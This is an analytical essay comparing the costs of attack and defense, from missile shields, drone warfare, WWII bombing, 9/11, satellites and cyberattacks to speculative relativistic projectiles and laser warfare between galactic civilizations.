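Even that goal needs care when the push is small. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence then takes many weapons and any war that breaks out is large. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and do less damage. This last result may hold for wars of conquest, which end when one side wins, but a short war of destruction can still ruin both countries.

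## What attack and defense have cost in practice

Either attack or defense can be cheaper in a model, depending on the prices used. Some of these prices come from real conflicts, but people sometimes compare the cost of an attack with the cost of building the target and sometimes with the cost of defending or restoring it.

The cost-exchange ratio is the attacker's cost of adding a weapon divided by the defender's cost of stopping it. A ratio above 1 favors the defender. News reports often invert the ratio, so "85 to 1" usually means that the defender pays 85 times as much as the attacker.

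### Shields against nuclear missiles

President Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 to find out whether the United States could shoot down nuclear missiles. In February 1985, his adviser Paul Nitze announced three tests for any such defense. It had to work, survive attacks on itself and be cost-effective at the margin, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). Reagan made the last two tests official policy that May in the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). The Soviets would have good reason not to build more missiles if each one cost them more than it cost the United States to stop, but they could overwhelm the shield if each one cost them less.

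There was no agreed ratio between the cost of a missile shield and the cost of defeating it. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* quotes a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as the shield, but argues that relative cost was no longer a sound reason to oppose the shield. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller calculated that adding interceptors in orbit would cost less than adding the missiles needed to overcome them. They assumed that the interceptors would have about 600 seconds to hit a large Soviet missile before it released all its warheads. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) puts the time below 360 seconds. With less time, each interceptor can cover less of the Earth, so the defender needs more of them.

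The best current estimate of missile defense costs comes from the Congressional Budget Office, which expects a system like Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in 2025, to cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that the 7,800 interceptors in orbit would cost $743 billion and could engage ten missiles at once. Satellites can't hover over a launch site, so keeping 20 within reach, two for each missile, requires thousands more elsewhere in orbit. Each interceptor lasts about five years, so the United States would have to launch roughly 30,000 over the two decades.

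That comes to $74 billion for each missile the space layer could engage. If one more intercontinental missile, with its silo and crew, costs an attacker $200 million over the same period, the cost-exchange ratio is about 0.003. This uses the average cost of defense rather than the cost of stopping an eleventh missile, but the two should be close because the number of satellites needed grows roughly in line with the number of missiles launched together from one place.

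The cost depends heavily on the price of each satellite, which CBO assumed was $22 million. Stein and colleagues used $1.3 million to be generous to the defender. At that price, about $4 billion up front would buy two shots at each of 34 new Russian missiles, but most of the warheads would get through because the missiles would already have released them. The general in charge of Golden Dome told Congress that the Pentagon won't produce space interceptors if they prove unaffordable, according to DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* (2026). Without space interceptors, CBO's estimate falls to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026).

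A defense can fail the marginal test and still be worth buying. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objects that the test can rule out a shield that works and survives attack, and that it assumes the adversary knows the true cost ratio. Suppose ten missiles would each kill 100,000 people. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a shield that stopped all ten would save about $13 trillion. It would be worth its $743 billion cost if the chance of such an attack over 20 years were more than about 6 percent.

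That calculation works only if the attacker can't afford many more missiles. It may hold for North Korea, but CBO expects that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the forces they already have.

The attacker's total costs can also be high. *Atomic Audit* (1998), by Stephen Schwartz and colleagues, estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on its nuclear weapons program from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars. Building the bombs accounted for about 7 percent of that. Most of the rest paid for the missiles, aircraft, submarines and people needed to deliver them, and for command systems and defenses. The arsenal could still have destroyed cities worth far more than $5.5 trillion, so destroying them would have cost much less than building them.

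### Drones

Since 2022 Russia has attacked Ukraine with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that explode on impact. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that each drone costs $35,000 and finds that about 90 percent failed to reach their targets through the end of 2024. Each hit on a defended target therefore cost Russia about $350,000, though a hit may fall well short of destroying the target. CSIS didn't calculate a cost-exchange ratio because the data don't show how Ukraine stopped each drone.

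The cost of shooting down a drone depends heavily on the method. A Patriot missile costs over $3 million and a NASAMS missile just over $1 million. Ukraine has increasingly replaced both with small interceptor drones. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) puts their price at $3,000 to $5,000 and their average success rate at over 60 percent. In February 2026 they flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or about one for every four sorties. Some interceptors that find no target can presumably fly again, so the cost per kill probably lies between the figures in the last two rows of this table.

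| How Ukraine stops a $35,000 drone | Cost to Ukraine | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One Patriot missile | $3 million | 0.01 |
| One NASAMS missile | $1 million | 0.03 |
| Interceptor drones, if every sortie uses one up | $12,600–21,000 | 1.7–2.8 |
| Interceptor drones, if 60 percent succeed | $5,000–8,300 | 4–7 |

These figures leave out radar and pilots' wages. They also make the cost comparison look too favorable to the defender when the target is a foam-and-plywood decoy, as about a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks are. But the change is too large for those costs to offset. By February, interceptor drones accounted for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv.

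Russia answered with faster, jet-powered drones. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. By late November, Ukraine was shooting down 77 percent of the jets and stopping 91 percent of other drones, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. About 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones still got through in one week. Stopping one jet can cost from $2,000 to $4 million, and only the cheap interceptors keep this affordable, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*. So within about a year, Ukraine gained a large advantage and then lost part of it.

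The price of a Shahed is also uncertain. United24 Media's *From 300K to 70K* reports that Russia first paid over $370,000 for each and now makes them for about $70,000, twice the CSIS figure. Using $70,000 would double every ratio in the table. Success rates vary even more. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that about 5 percent of drones hit their targets in some large attacks, while 66 percent did on one day in August 2025. At $35,000 a drone, each hit cost Russia about $700,000 at the lower rate and $53,000 at the higher one.

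Countries without cheap interceptors have done much worse. In the first weeks of the 2026 Iran war, Iran launched more than 1,475 drones and 260 ballistic missiles at targets in the Gulf, according to Small Wars Journal's *Burning Patriots, Borrowing Lessons* (2026). The United States and its allies shot down over 1,600 of them, largely with Patriots at about $3 million each. If every interception had taken one Patriot, the defense would have cost $4.8 billion. At $50,000 each, the drones cost about $74 million, though Iran also had to pay for the ballistic missiles, which narrows the gap. OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026) reports that US officials were worried about running out of interceptors. More money can't quickly fix a shortage, because factories take time to make more interceptors.

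CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* warns that comparing the cost of an interceptor with the cost of its target can mislead. In the Red Sea, the US Navy fired $2 million missiles at drones said to cost $2,000, a thousandth as much. But War on the Rocks points out that such a shot may save a $2.5 billion destroyer and its crew. Even if only the ship is counted, the shot is worth taking if the drone has more than a 1 in 1,250 chance of destroying the ship. The captain should therefore fire, but the navy should still look for a cheaper way to stop large numbers of drones.

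### Bombing Germany

In the Second World War, Britain and the United States spent years trying to destroy German industry by bombing while Germany defended and repaired it. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study, counted nearly 2.7 million tons of bombs dropped. The Allies lost about 40,000 aircraft and nearly 160,000 airmen. British analysts estimated that Bomber Command used about 7 percent of Britain's war effort.

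German arms production still roughly tripled between early 1942 and the middle of 1944, though it would presumably have grown more without the bombing. The Survey estimated that raids on cities reduced Germany's total production by about 9 percent in 1943 and 17 percent in 1944. Comparing the cost of the bombing with this lost production leaves out what Germany spent on defense, which the historian Richard Overy also counts, including roughly 30 percent of the guns it made in 1944. The bombing killed at least 300,000 German civilians. Nobody has a precise ratio that covers all of this, but the campaign was expensive, taking a large part of the output of two big economies.

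The effect of bombing depended heavily on the choice of target. American planners thought German industry couldn't do without ball bearings, so in October 1943 they sent 291 bombers to the factories at Schweinfurt and lost 60. But Germany had stocks of bearings, moved production elsewhere and redesigned machines to need fewer. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks on bearing factories had any measurable effect on essential war production.

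Synthetic fuel was much harder to replace. After the Allies began attacking the plants in May 1944, their monthly output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs, so the Allies had to keep bombing the plants. They needed 22 attacks and more than 6,000 bomber flights to hold the large plant at Leuna to an average of 9 percent of its capacity.

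### September 11

The September 11 attacks of 2001 are the usual example of cheap destruction. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. In 2002, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that cleaning up and replacing the lost property in New York would cost $21.6 billion. That is at least $43,000 of restoration for every dollar spent on the plot, not counting the deaths of nearly 3,000 people.

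The plot's cost excludes the cost of running al-Qaeda, which the CIA put at about $30 million a year, according to the Commission. Adding a full year of that lowers the ratio to about 700 to 1, which is still large. The hijackers also used airliners and fuel that others had paid for, much as the Los Angeles arsonist burned books that others had paid for.

The September 11 attacks depended on passengers and crew expecting that a hijacker would land the plane and make demands. People on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back. The plane crashed in a field short of its target, killing everyone on board. The method had stopped working reliably within about an hour and a half.

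Airlines later fitted stronger cockpit doors. Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated in 2008 that these cost the United States about $40 million a year. That annual cost is 80 times what the plot cost, so attacking was cheaper than defending against even this one method. But it is also less than a fifth of a percent of the property damage, so the doors were worth buying if they had even a small chance of preventing a repeat each year. The government also spends billions a year on airport security, partly because the next attacker may try something else.

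### Satellites

Satellites follow predictable paths, are hard to armor and cost a lot to build. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman, a US Space Force officer, puts the price of a new GPS satellite at about $497 million. In 2008 the United States spent $40 to $60 million to shoot down one of its own spy satellites, which had cost hundreds of millions. Goodman conservatively puts the cost ratio at one to four in the attacker's favor.

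Nobody was defending the satellite, so this example compares the cost of destroying with the cost of building, although he presents it as a balance between offense and defense. The satellite had also stopped working, so the shot destroyed little of value. But if a missile that cheap can destroy a working satellite worth several times as much, anyone who depends on a few large satellites is vulnerable.

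One solution is to use many small satellites. Van Son estimates in *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain* that SpaceX spends about $1.84 million to build and launch each satellite in Starlink, its internet network. The kind of missile used in 2008 costs about $9.5 million, five times as much. Based on Goodman's figure for the whole 2008 operation, an attack would cost 20 to 30 times as much as the satellite. Users would hardly notice the loss of one satellite, because their terminals would connect to another.

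Starlink now has more than 10,000 satellites. At Van Son's prices, shooting down half of them would cost about $47 billion and replacing that half about $9 billion, so destruction is more expensive than restoration here. Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, adds that small satellites are harder to target and can move out of the way. He thinks the advantage in space is shifting to the defense, though he considers GPS a serious weak point until something can quickly replace it.

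Kleitz (2025) disagrees in *In Defense of Space Offense*. He argues that defenders in space lose most of the advantages they have on the ground, where they can hide, build fortifications and stay near their supplies. Goodman also doubts that small satellites can do every job that large ones do now.

Van Son's price for an attack may also be too high, because he assumes a missile that wasn't designed to shoot down cheap satellites. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study of small weapons built for attacking the orbiting interceptors that the United States was then planning. Like cheap satellites, those interceptors were small and numerous. The study found that the attacker would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 if the interceptors had no defenses. The weapons that Russia and China have tested probably cost much more than the study assumed, but the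 cost could fall if someone had a reason to make thousands.

An attacker may also be able to disable a great many satellites at once with a nuclear explosion in orbit, which would be a common-cause failure on a very large scale. US officials have said that Russia is working on a weapon of this kind. Using one would also damage other countries' satellites, including those of Russia's friends, so Russia would have more to consider than the weapon's price. Van Son makes a good case about the missiles that exist today, but a country with thousands of satellites could still lose a contest in space.

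### Computer attacks

The most famous cyberattack was expensive, although breaking into computers has a reputation for being cheap. Around 2010, a program called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Van Son cites the scholar Rebecca Slayton's estimate that the United States and Israel spent about $300 million developing and using it, while defense, repairs and lost production cost Iran only about $14 million. The attackers therefore spent about 21 times what the attack cost Iran. They may still have thought it worthwhile, since they presumably valued delaying Iran's nuclear program at far more than $14 million. Hammes notes that Stuxnet damaged about a fifth of the centrifuges, but that Iran's production reportedly rose during the period.

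Other attacks have done far more damage relative to their cost. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Nobody has published what NotPetya cost to write, but the cost was surely a tiny fraction of the damage.

Hammes quotes an argument that people confuse the cost of one break-in with the cost of being able to break in repeatedly. Another break-in may be cheap once an attacker has the tools, but the attacker first has to pay for research, equipment, software and training. A $10 million program costs $1 million per target if it hits ten targets, and $1,000 per target if it hits ten thousand.

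A shortage of skilled hackers used to protect many badly defended companies. Hackers were scarce partly because the work was slow. Murphy and Stone cite an estimate that turning a newly found flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. Many people with the right skills could also earn a comfortable living legally, and police sometimes caught those who turned to crime. Companies often spent heavily on security only after a successful attack.

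AI can substitute for some of this skilled labor, which makes attacks faster and cheaper. Murphy and Stone therefore argue that badly defended companies will have to fix flaws even faster than the best-defended companies do now.

More attackers don't by themselves make defense more expensive. Installing an update costs a company the same whether one attacker or a thousand then tries the flaw it fixes. The costs are much less favorable for a company that hasn't installed the update, because it may now face attackers who would once have gone after somebody richer. Comparing only attack and defense also leaves out the cost of recovering from a successful attack, which can be far more than the cost of the update, especially if the company has no backups.

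### The attacks that leave no ratio

Successful attacks like September 11 become famous and failed ones are often forgotten, so anyone collecting examples of cheap destruction will find the successes first. Few people remember al-Qaeda's attempt in January 2000 to attack the US destroyer *The Sullivans* in a Yemeni harbor, which failed when the attackers' overloaded boat sank. Nine months later the group hit another destroyer, the *Cole*, killing 17 sailors and causing about $250 million of damage. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was wealthy and spent years developing biological weapons in the early 1990s, but those weapons killed nobody.

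Counting only famous attacks can make destruction look much cheaper than it is. Suppose 100 groups each spend $500,000 on a plot. Ninety-nine fail, and one does $20 billion of damage. The successful plot did $40,000 of damage for every dollar spent on it, but all the plots together did $400 for every dollar. That is still a very high return, so focusing on famous cases can exaggerate destruction's advantage even when the advantage is real. The drone figures are less prone to this error because the $350,000 cost per hit includes the nine drones that missed.

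The Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* argues that the main benefit of air defense is deterring enemies from sending bombers, and that cost-exchange ratios leave out the attacks it deters. This benefit is real but hard to measure, because measuring it requires knowing what the enemy would have done without the defense. People who sell air defense can therefore claim this benefit even for a system that deterred nobody.

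Attackers also choose their targets. If burglars avoid houses with alarms, the average cost of a burglary is the cost of burgling houses without them. The cheapest attacks on record probably reflect the weakest targets more than typical ones.

Some omissions from the public record make destruction look more expensive than it is. Governments may hide how badly a defense performed, and companies may keep quiet about a break-in to protect their reputation. A good spy can copy a company's files without anyone noticing, so the company doesn't know it has a loss to report.

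## Attack and defense between mature civilizations

At technological maturity, when both sides can make nearly anything that physics allows, the resources needed for an attack would depend mostly on how much energy it takes, how much a beam spreads on the way to its target, and how old the attacker's information is when the attack arrives. We can estimate all three, at least roughly.

### A tonne at nine-tenths of light speed

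A relativistic projectile is an object launched at a large fraction of the speed of light that destroys by its energy of motion. It needs no explosive. Its energy is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here m is the projectile's mass, v its speed and c the speed of light. *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), a proposal for sending small probes to the stars, uses this formula to show that one kilogram moving at 0.3c has about a megaton of kinetic energy.

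A one-tonne projectile moving at 0.9 of light speed (γ ≈ 2.29) carries about 1.2 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, or nearly 28,000 megatons. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen 2013) puts the world's nuclear stockpile at 6,500 megatons. Humanity takes about ten weeks to use as much energy as the projectile carries, while the sun emits that much in a third of a microsecond.

Breaking Earth apart so that the pieces never fall back together takes about 2 × 10^32 joules, or some two trillion such projectiles. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs hit with very roughly 4 × 10^23 joules, the energy of about 3,500 projectiles. The comparison is loose, since fast projectiles would heat the air more and throw up less rock, but by this estimate killing the life on Earth takes around 500 million times less energy than destroying the planet.

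### Beams between galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the fullest argument that defense wins at this scale. He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. He assumes that a different civilization fills each galaxy and uses the energy of all its stars, that the two civilizations are about equally strong, and that nothing travels faster than light. Millidge concludes that an attacker would have to use far more matter and energy than a prepared defender. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours retold the argument in a 2026 video and reached the same conclusion.

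Both begin with lasers. Each star would have a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that catches most of its light, and many of these spheres could fire lasers at one spot. Millidge puts their combined power at 10^35 watts. The target would get no warning, because no sign of the attack could arrive before the laser light itself.

He says such a beam would vaporize Earth in 10 microseconds, and Wiblin says a few microseconds. Both are too short. Dividing 2 × 10^32 joules by 10^35 watts gives two milliseconds. That hardly matters to anyone on Earth, but a second slip matters more. Millidge thinks that mirrors thousands of kilometers across could hold the beam to a spot a few hundred kilometers wide. Light spreads as it travels, though, and the radius of the spot is about

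1.22 × wavelength × distance / width of the mirror

For light with a wavelength of one micrometer and a mirror 1,000 km wide, the spot in the other galaxy has a radius of about 30 million km. Shrinking it to 300 km requires a mirror, or a set of mirrors working as one, about 10^11 meters across, two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the sun. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, points out this error but overestimates the required width at 10^14 to 10^15 meters, at least a thousand times what its own formula gives.

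Even with the wider spot, Earth would absorb enough energy from the full 10^35 watts to break apart in about half a day. A single star's output, sent through a 1,000 km mirror, would still light Earth about a hundred times as brightly as the sun does and soon kill everything on the exposed side.

The critique also objects that emitters scattered across a galaxy can't coordinate during a battle because signals between them take thousands of years, but they could follow a timetable agreed long before. Its objection to Millidge's suggestion of hiding behind a black hole is stronger. A black hole bends passing light inward, so some of the beam would converge on whoever was sheltering there.

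### Hitting something that moves

The attacker's main difficulty is aiming. Someone in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. A good astronomer could predict the orbits of stars and planets that far ahead, but a habitat with an engine can change course.

Suppose a habitat changes its speed by up to one meter per second, about a slow walk, in a direction the attacker can't predict. The attacker must then cover every place it could have reached. Suppose also that destroying it takes 10^10 joules per square meter, enough to boil away a wall with about a tonne of steel behind each square meter. Ignoring gravity, the cost of covering the whole area depends on distance like this:

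| Distance between the two sides | Age of the aim when the beam lands | Where the habitat could be | Output of one sun-like star needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-minutes (Earth to Mars) | 20 minutes | within 1.2 km | a ten-billionth of a second |
| 4.2 light-years (nearest star) | 8.5 years | within 270,000 km | 6 seconds |
| 50,000 light-years (half the Milky Way) | 100,000 years | within 3 billion km | 26 years |
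| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | within 160 billion km | 65,000 years |

The energy the attacker needs grows with the square of both the distance and the habitat's change of speed. If the habitat can change its speed by a kilometer per second, every figure in the last column rises a millionfold. An attacker in Andromeda would then have to fire its 10^35-watt beam for about 250 years to be sure of destroying one habitat, and would also destroy anything else in the beam's path. For a habitat of a billion tonnes, that change of speed takes about 5 × 10^17 joules, plus whatever the engine wastes. Covering the area where the habitat could be takes the same energy whether the beam's spot is wide or narrow.

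Moving ships have the same protection. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers civilizations that live aboard ships traveling close to light speed, and proposes that they reduce threats by following unpredictable paths. However, they would have less time to notice new enemies. A ship flying toward Earth with a Lorentz factor of 10,000 would see our 10,000-year rise from hunting and gathering in less than a year of ship time.

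Millidge therefore advises a defender to keep nothing vital on a predictable path. He writes that attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". The defender would extract the hydrogen from the stars and distribute it among billions of habitats that shift their orbits at random. It would treat anything that has to stay put as expendable and keep some factories cold and dark as a reserve.

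### Pushing a projectile aside

Unlike beams, projectiles can search for their targets on the way. Millidge expects them to survey the defender's galaxy during the last ten thousand to a hundred thousand years of flight, then steer toward particular habitats. But they also give the defender warning, since a projectile from Andromeda travelling at 0.9 of light speed arrives nearly 280,000 years after the light from its launch.

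The defender only has to make a projectile miss, not stop it, and far more courses miss than hit. The same holds for asteroids. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* argues that aiming one at Earth is harder than turning one away, so bombardment favors the defense.

Suppose a defender first sees a one-tonne projectile at 0.9 of light speed when it appears to be one light-hour away. The light took 3,600 seconds to arrive and the projectile takes 4,000 seconds to cover the same distance, so the projectile is now 360 light-seconds away and will hit in 400 seconds. A beam fired at once meets it about 190 seconds later, about 210 seconds before it would hit.

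To miss by 100 km, the projectile has to drift sideways at 475 meters per second for those 210 seconds. Its sideways momentum must therefore reach

γmv ≈ 2.29 × 1,000 × 475 ≈ 1.1 million kilogram-meters per second

Light carries momentum equal to its energy divided by c, so the projectile must absorb about 3 × 10^14 joules, or about three millionths of its own energy. The attacker used at least 350,000 times as much energy to launch it.

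The example makes defense look easier than it is in some ways. The light has to come from the side, because a beam from the target would hit the projectile head-on and mostly slow it down. The defender also has to emit more light than the projectile absorbs. At that range, a mirror one kilometer wide makes a spot about 70 meters in radius, and a projectile one meter across catches only one part in 19,000 of the light. Emitting enough takes 6 × 10^18 joules, around 5 percent of the projectile's energy. With a mirror 100 meters wide, the defender needs five times the projectile's energy and no longer has an advantage.

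In another way the example is too pessimistic. The 3 × 10^14 joules is tens of thousands of times the energy needed to boil a tonne of metal. If the projectile absorbed that much, the vapor would keep flying at nearly the same speed, but it would spread across tens of thousands of kilometers before arriving, and a small habitat would catch almost none of it. Boiling the projectile takes only about 10^10 joules, and that is enough if it happens early enough for the gas to spread.

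### Late detection, steering and swarms

If the defender first sees the projectile one light-minute away, less than seven seconds remain before impact, and the push has to be sixty times as strong. The energy needed is still only a few ten-thousandths of the projectile's own. A faster projectile leaves less time. At 0.99 of light speed, a defender who first sees it one light-hour away has 36 seconds.

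The defender has a bigger problem if the projectile can steer. At 0.9 of light speed, an approaching projectile is ten times closer than it looks. In the example, the defender's information about its position is nearly 3,800 seconds old when the beam arrives. If the projectile can sidestep at ten meters per second, it could be anywhere in a circle 38 km in radius. Filling that circle with enough light to deflect the projectile would take about 16,000 times the projectile's own energy. The low-energy deflection therefore works only against a projectile that holds its course.

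The defender can solve this by intercepting the projectile farther out. Suppose small stations are spread over a sphere one light-hour in radius, so that every incoming path passes within one light-second of a station. The station's information about the projectile's position is then only about two seconds out of date, and the projectile can't have strayed more than 20 meters. Boiling it would take on the order of 10^13 joules, less than a millionth of the projectile's own energy, and the vapor would have more than an hour to spread. The sphere needs about 52 million stations. At 1,000 tonnes each, they would weigh as much as an asteroid three or four kilometers wide, which isn't much for a civilization that can take stars apart. The stations would protect everything inside the sphere.

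Attackers can respond with swarms. Millidge expects projectiles to break up near their targets and arrive in waves timed to overwhelm the lasers. If a tonne splits into 1,000 one-kilogram pieces, each still carries 28 megatons of energy. Each piece needs a thousandth as much heat to boil but catches a hundredth as much light, so boiling them all with separate shots takes about a hundred times as much light in total as boiling the intact projectile. That is still little energy compared with what the attacker used. Finding and hitting 1,000 objects that pass within the same second or two is harder. Attackers could also destroy the stations first. If ten thousand pieces cross one station's patch of sky, the result depends on how many shots the station can fire, which nobody knows.

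Dust helps the defender because hitting a one-milligram grain at 0.9 of light speed releases as much energy as 28 tonnes of TNT. If the defender spread about 16,000 tonnes of such grains over a circle 1,000 km in radius, a projectile one meter wide would hit four on average. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) examined damage to quartz and graphite craft from gas and dust already in interstellar space, at up to half of light speed. An attacker could send a shield or expendable forerunners ahead to clear a path, and the defender would then need to lay more dust.

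All of this depends on seeing the projectile in time. Millidge thinks detection probably favors the defender. Attackers can keep a projectile cold and dark, but *Novel Technosignatures* (2020) explains that whatever heat a fast object gives off is concentrated ahead of it. An observer straight ahead of an object moving at 0.9 of light speed receives about 360 times as much heat as from the same object at rest. The thin gas inside a galaxy would also heat the projectile, to several hundred degrees by a rough estimate, so it would glow in the infrared.

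With present technology the defender would do much worse. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might detect a large fusion-powered probe travelling at 0.12 of light speed when it was 10 to 20 times as far away as the sun. That would give 12 to 24 hours' warning of an impact of about 145,000 megatons.

### Fleets that have to stop

A projectile can hit at full speed, but an invasion fleet has to slow down, and that makes it the weakest of Millidge's three weapons. If the ships brake with rockets, they must carry the fuel all the way. Wiblin describes this as roughly doubling the load, which is far too mild for a fast ship. The ratio of a ship's mass before braking to its mass afterward is

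[(1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c)]^(c/2u)

where u is the speed of the exhaust. With exhaust at a tenth of light speed, stopping from 0.9 of light speed takes about 2.5 million tonnes of ship for every tonne that arrives. Stopping from 0.1 of light speed takes less than three, but then the voyage from Andromeda lasts 25 million years.

According to the critique, ships could brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, which drags against the gas between the stars. Millidge had already anticipated this, arguing that the drag would make the ships glow. Whether they brake with fuel or a sail, the ships spend thousands of years slowing down in plain view, and then face an enemy with all its industry at hand.

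In his scenario, the attackers therefore send small self-replicating machines late in the war, after bombardment has opened gaps in the defender's sensor coverage. If some survive and build lasers, they can fight from inside the defender's galaxy, using targeting information that is thousands of years old instead of millions. Attackers who stay in their home galaxy won't see the results of their first strike for millions of years.

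Millidge says that a war of conquest would be irrational because the attacker would use more resources than it could gain by settling the ruins. That loss wouldn't deter an attacker that wants destruction for its own sake, and he allows that such an attacker could keep up a siege almost indefinitely. The siege would still use more of the attacker's energy than the defender's.

### What it costs to be a fog

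Defense overhead is the value given up by arranging things to survive attack instead of to work most efficiently. It may be the largest loss in Millidge's plan, and he admits that it could be severe. A Dyson sphere is efficient because it uses a star that already exists and burns by itself. A dense computer runs faster than a scattered one because signals travel shorter distances between its parts. A signal crosses a computer 100,000 km wide in a third of a second, but takes a year to travel between habitats one light-year apart, about 100 million times as long.

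A civilization also cannot stay concentrated in peacetime and scatter when danger appears, because beams arrive without warning. How much it loses by scattering in advance depends on what it values. The loss may be small if it mostly values people living in communities that seldom need answers from far away, but scattering one enormous mind might defeat nearly all of that mind's purpose.

Giving up the stars may also be hard. Pulling the sun apart would use less than a thousandth of the energy in its hydrogen, but that is still as much energy as the sun now emits in tens of millions of years. The habitats would then have to fuse the hydrogen themselves. Carl Shulman, discussing space warfare on the Dwarkesh Podcast, pointed out that fusing ordinary hydrogen is exceedingly hard outside a star. If small reactors can't do it, the habitats will depend on power from stars, whose locations an attacker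 would know.

Between galaxies, though, even a star can dodge a beam. A giant mirror on one side of the sun would turn sunlight into a weak thrust, which in five million years could shift the sun by about half a light-year, thousands of times the width of the beam. Against an enemy at the nearest star, the same mirror would move the sun only 10 or 20 km before the beam arrived. The most efficient structures are thus too big to dodge at short range, where dodging matters most.

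### Close neighbors and unequal rivals

Millidge's argument depends almost entirely on distance. At the nearest star, six seconds of starlight is enough to cover every place a habitat could be if it keeps moving slightly. Within a single star system, an attacker can see and hit almost anything within minutes. Millidge accepts this, and for neighboring star systems or factions that share a galaxy, he thinks attack and defense are much more evenly balanced, with perhaps a small advantage for defense.

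Most conflicts would probably begin at short range. A civilization's nearest neighbors are likely to be its own colonies. Korhonen suggests that members of the same species might be the greatest danger to a civilization that shows itself to be aggressive. An attacker already inside the ring of stations would not have to get past it.

Millidge's claim is about how many resources each side needs to achieve the same effect, and this could favor defense whichever side has more. The critique therefore goes too far in calling the result circular for assuming two equal sides. But even if defense took a thousandth of the resources that attack does, a civilization with a million stars could overwhelm one with a single star.

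Shulman gave a reason why a civilization might choose to attack. A star releases its energy over billions of years. If an attack uses a thousand years of a star's output and captures another star for a billion years, the attacker gains a million times the energy it used. Even with a one in a thousand chance of success, the expected gain would be a thousand times the energy used. Shulman also described how a defender could respond with a scorched-earth strategy. If the defender can release a star's energy quickly, for example by feeding the star to a black hole, it can use that energy to fight and leave little to capture. He declined to say which side would win.

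Attackers must also worry about survivors. Korhonen argues that to escape punishment, an attacker must find every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and face no third civilization ready to punish it. If each condition is 95 percent likely to hold, the chance of punishment is 18.5 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 34 percent. A few thousand survivors could be enough to rebuild. Korhonen says that 5,000 people, growing by 1 percent a year, would number seven billion in a little over 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, which is still short on interstellar timescales.

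The possibility that a third party will intervene complicates the case for striking first. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) gives the example of a civilization whose neighbor is certain to attack it. The civilization has a 90 percent chance of surviving a round in which it isn't attacked. The neighbor's attack would destroy it 99 percent of the time, and its own strike would destroy the neighbor 90 percent of the time. Over three rounds, it is present for an average of 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is better whenever the chance that an undetected third party will act is at most 44.5 percent. Above that, waiting is better under some beliefs about the third party, which might punish a strike or help a civilization that held back. With 200 later rounds, the limit drops below 4 percent.

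Dam doesn't show that such strangers exist or would be helpful. The proof shows that the argument for striking first is not conclusive, but it doesn't provide an argument for peace.

Unknown physics could change any of these estimates. Millidge assumes at the start that wormholes and faster-than-light travel are impossible, and says his conclusions may not hold otherwise. He also leaves out vacuum decay, which a target couldn't escape by dodging. Technologically mature civilizations would no longer face surprises of this kind, but people in 2026 trying to work out how those civilizations would fight still could.

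### Before anyone has scattered

Every defense described so far takes preparation that humanity hasn't done. We live on one planet, whose orbit a distant astronomer could predict for millions of years. Moving to Mars or building a Dyson sphere would only add targets on predictable paths. Millidge concludes that putting part of civilization in freely moving habitats, far from any obvious orbit, is an important precaution to take soon.

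Wiblin is less worried. He thinks we could almost certainly scatter backups around the solar system within 1,000 years, and that an attack before then is very unlikely, since nobody has attacked in the past billion years. Both men take Earth's survival as evidence that no murderous civilization lives nearby.

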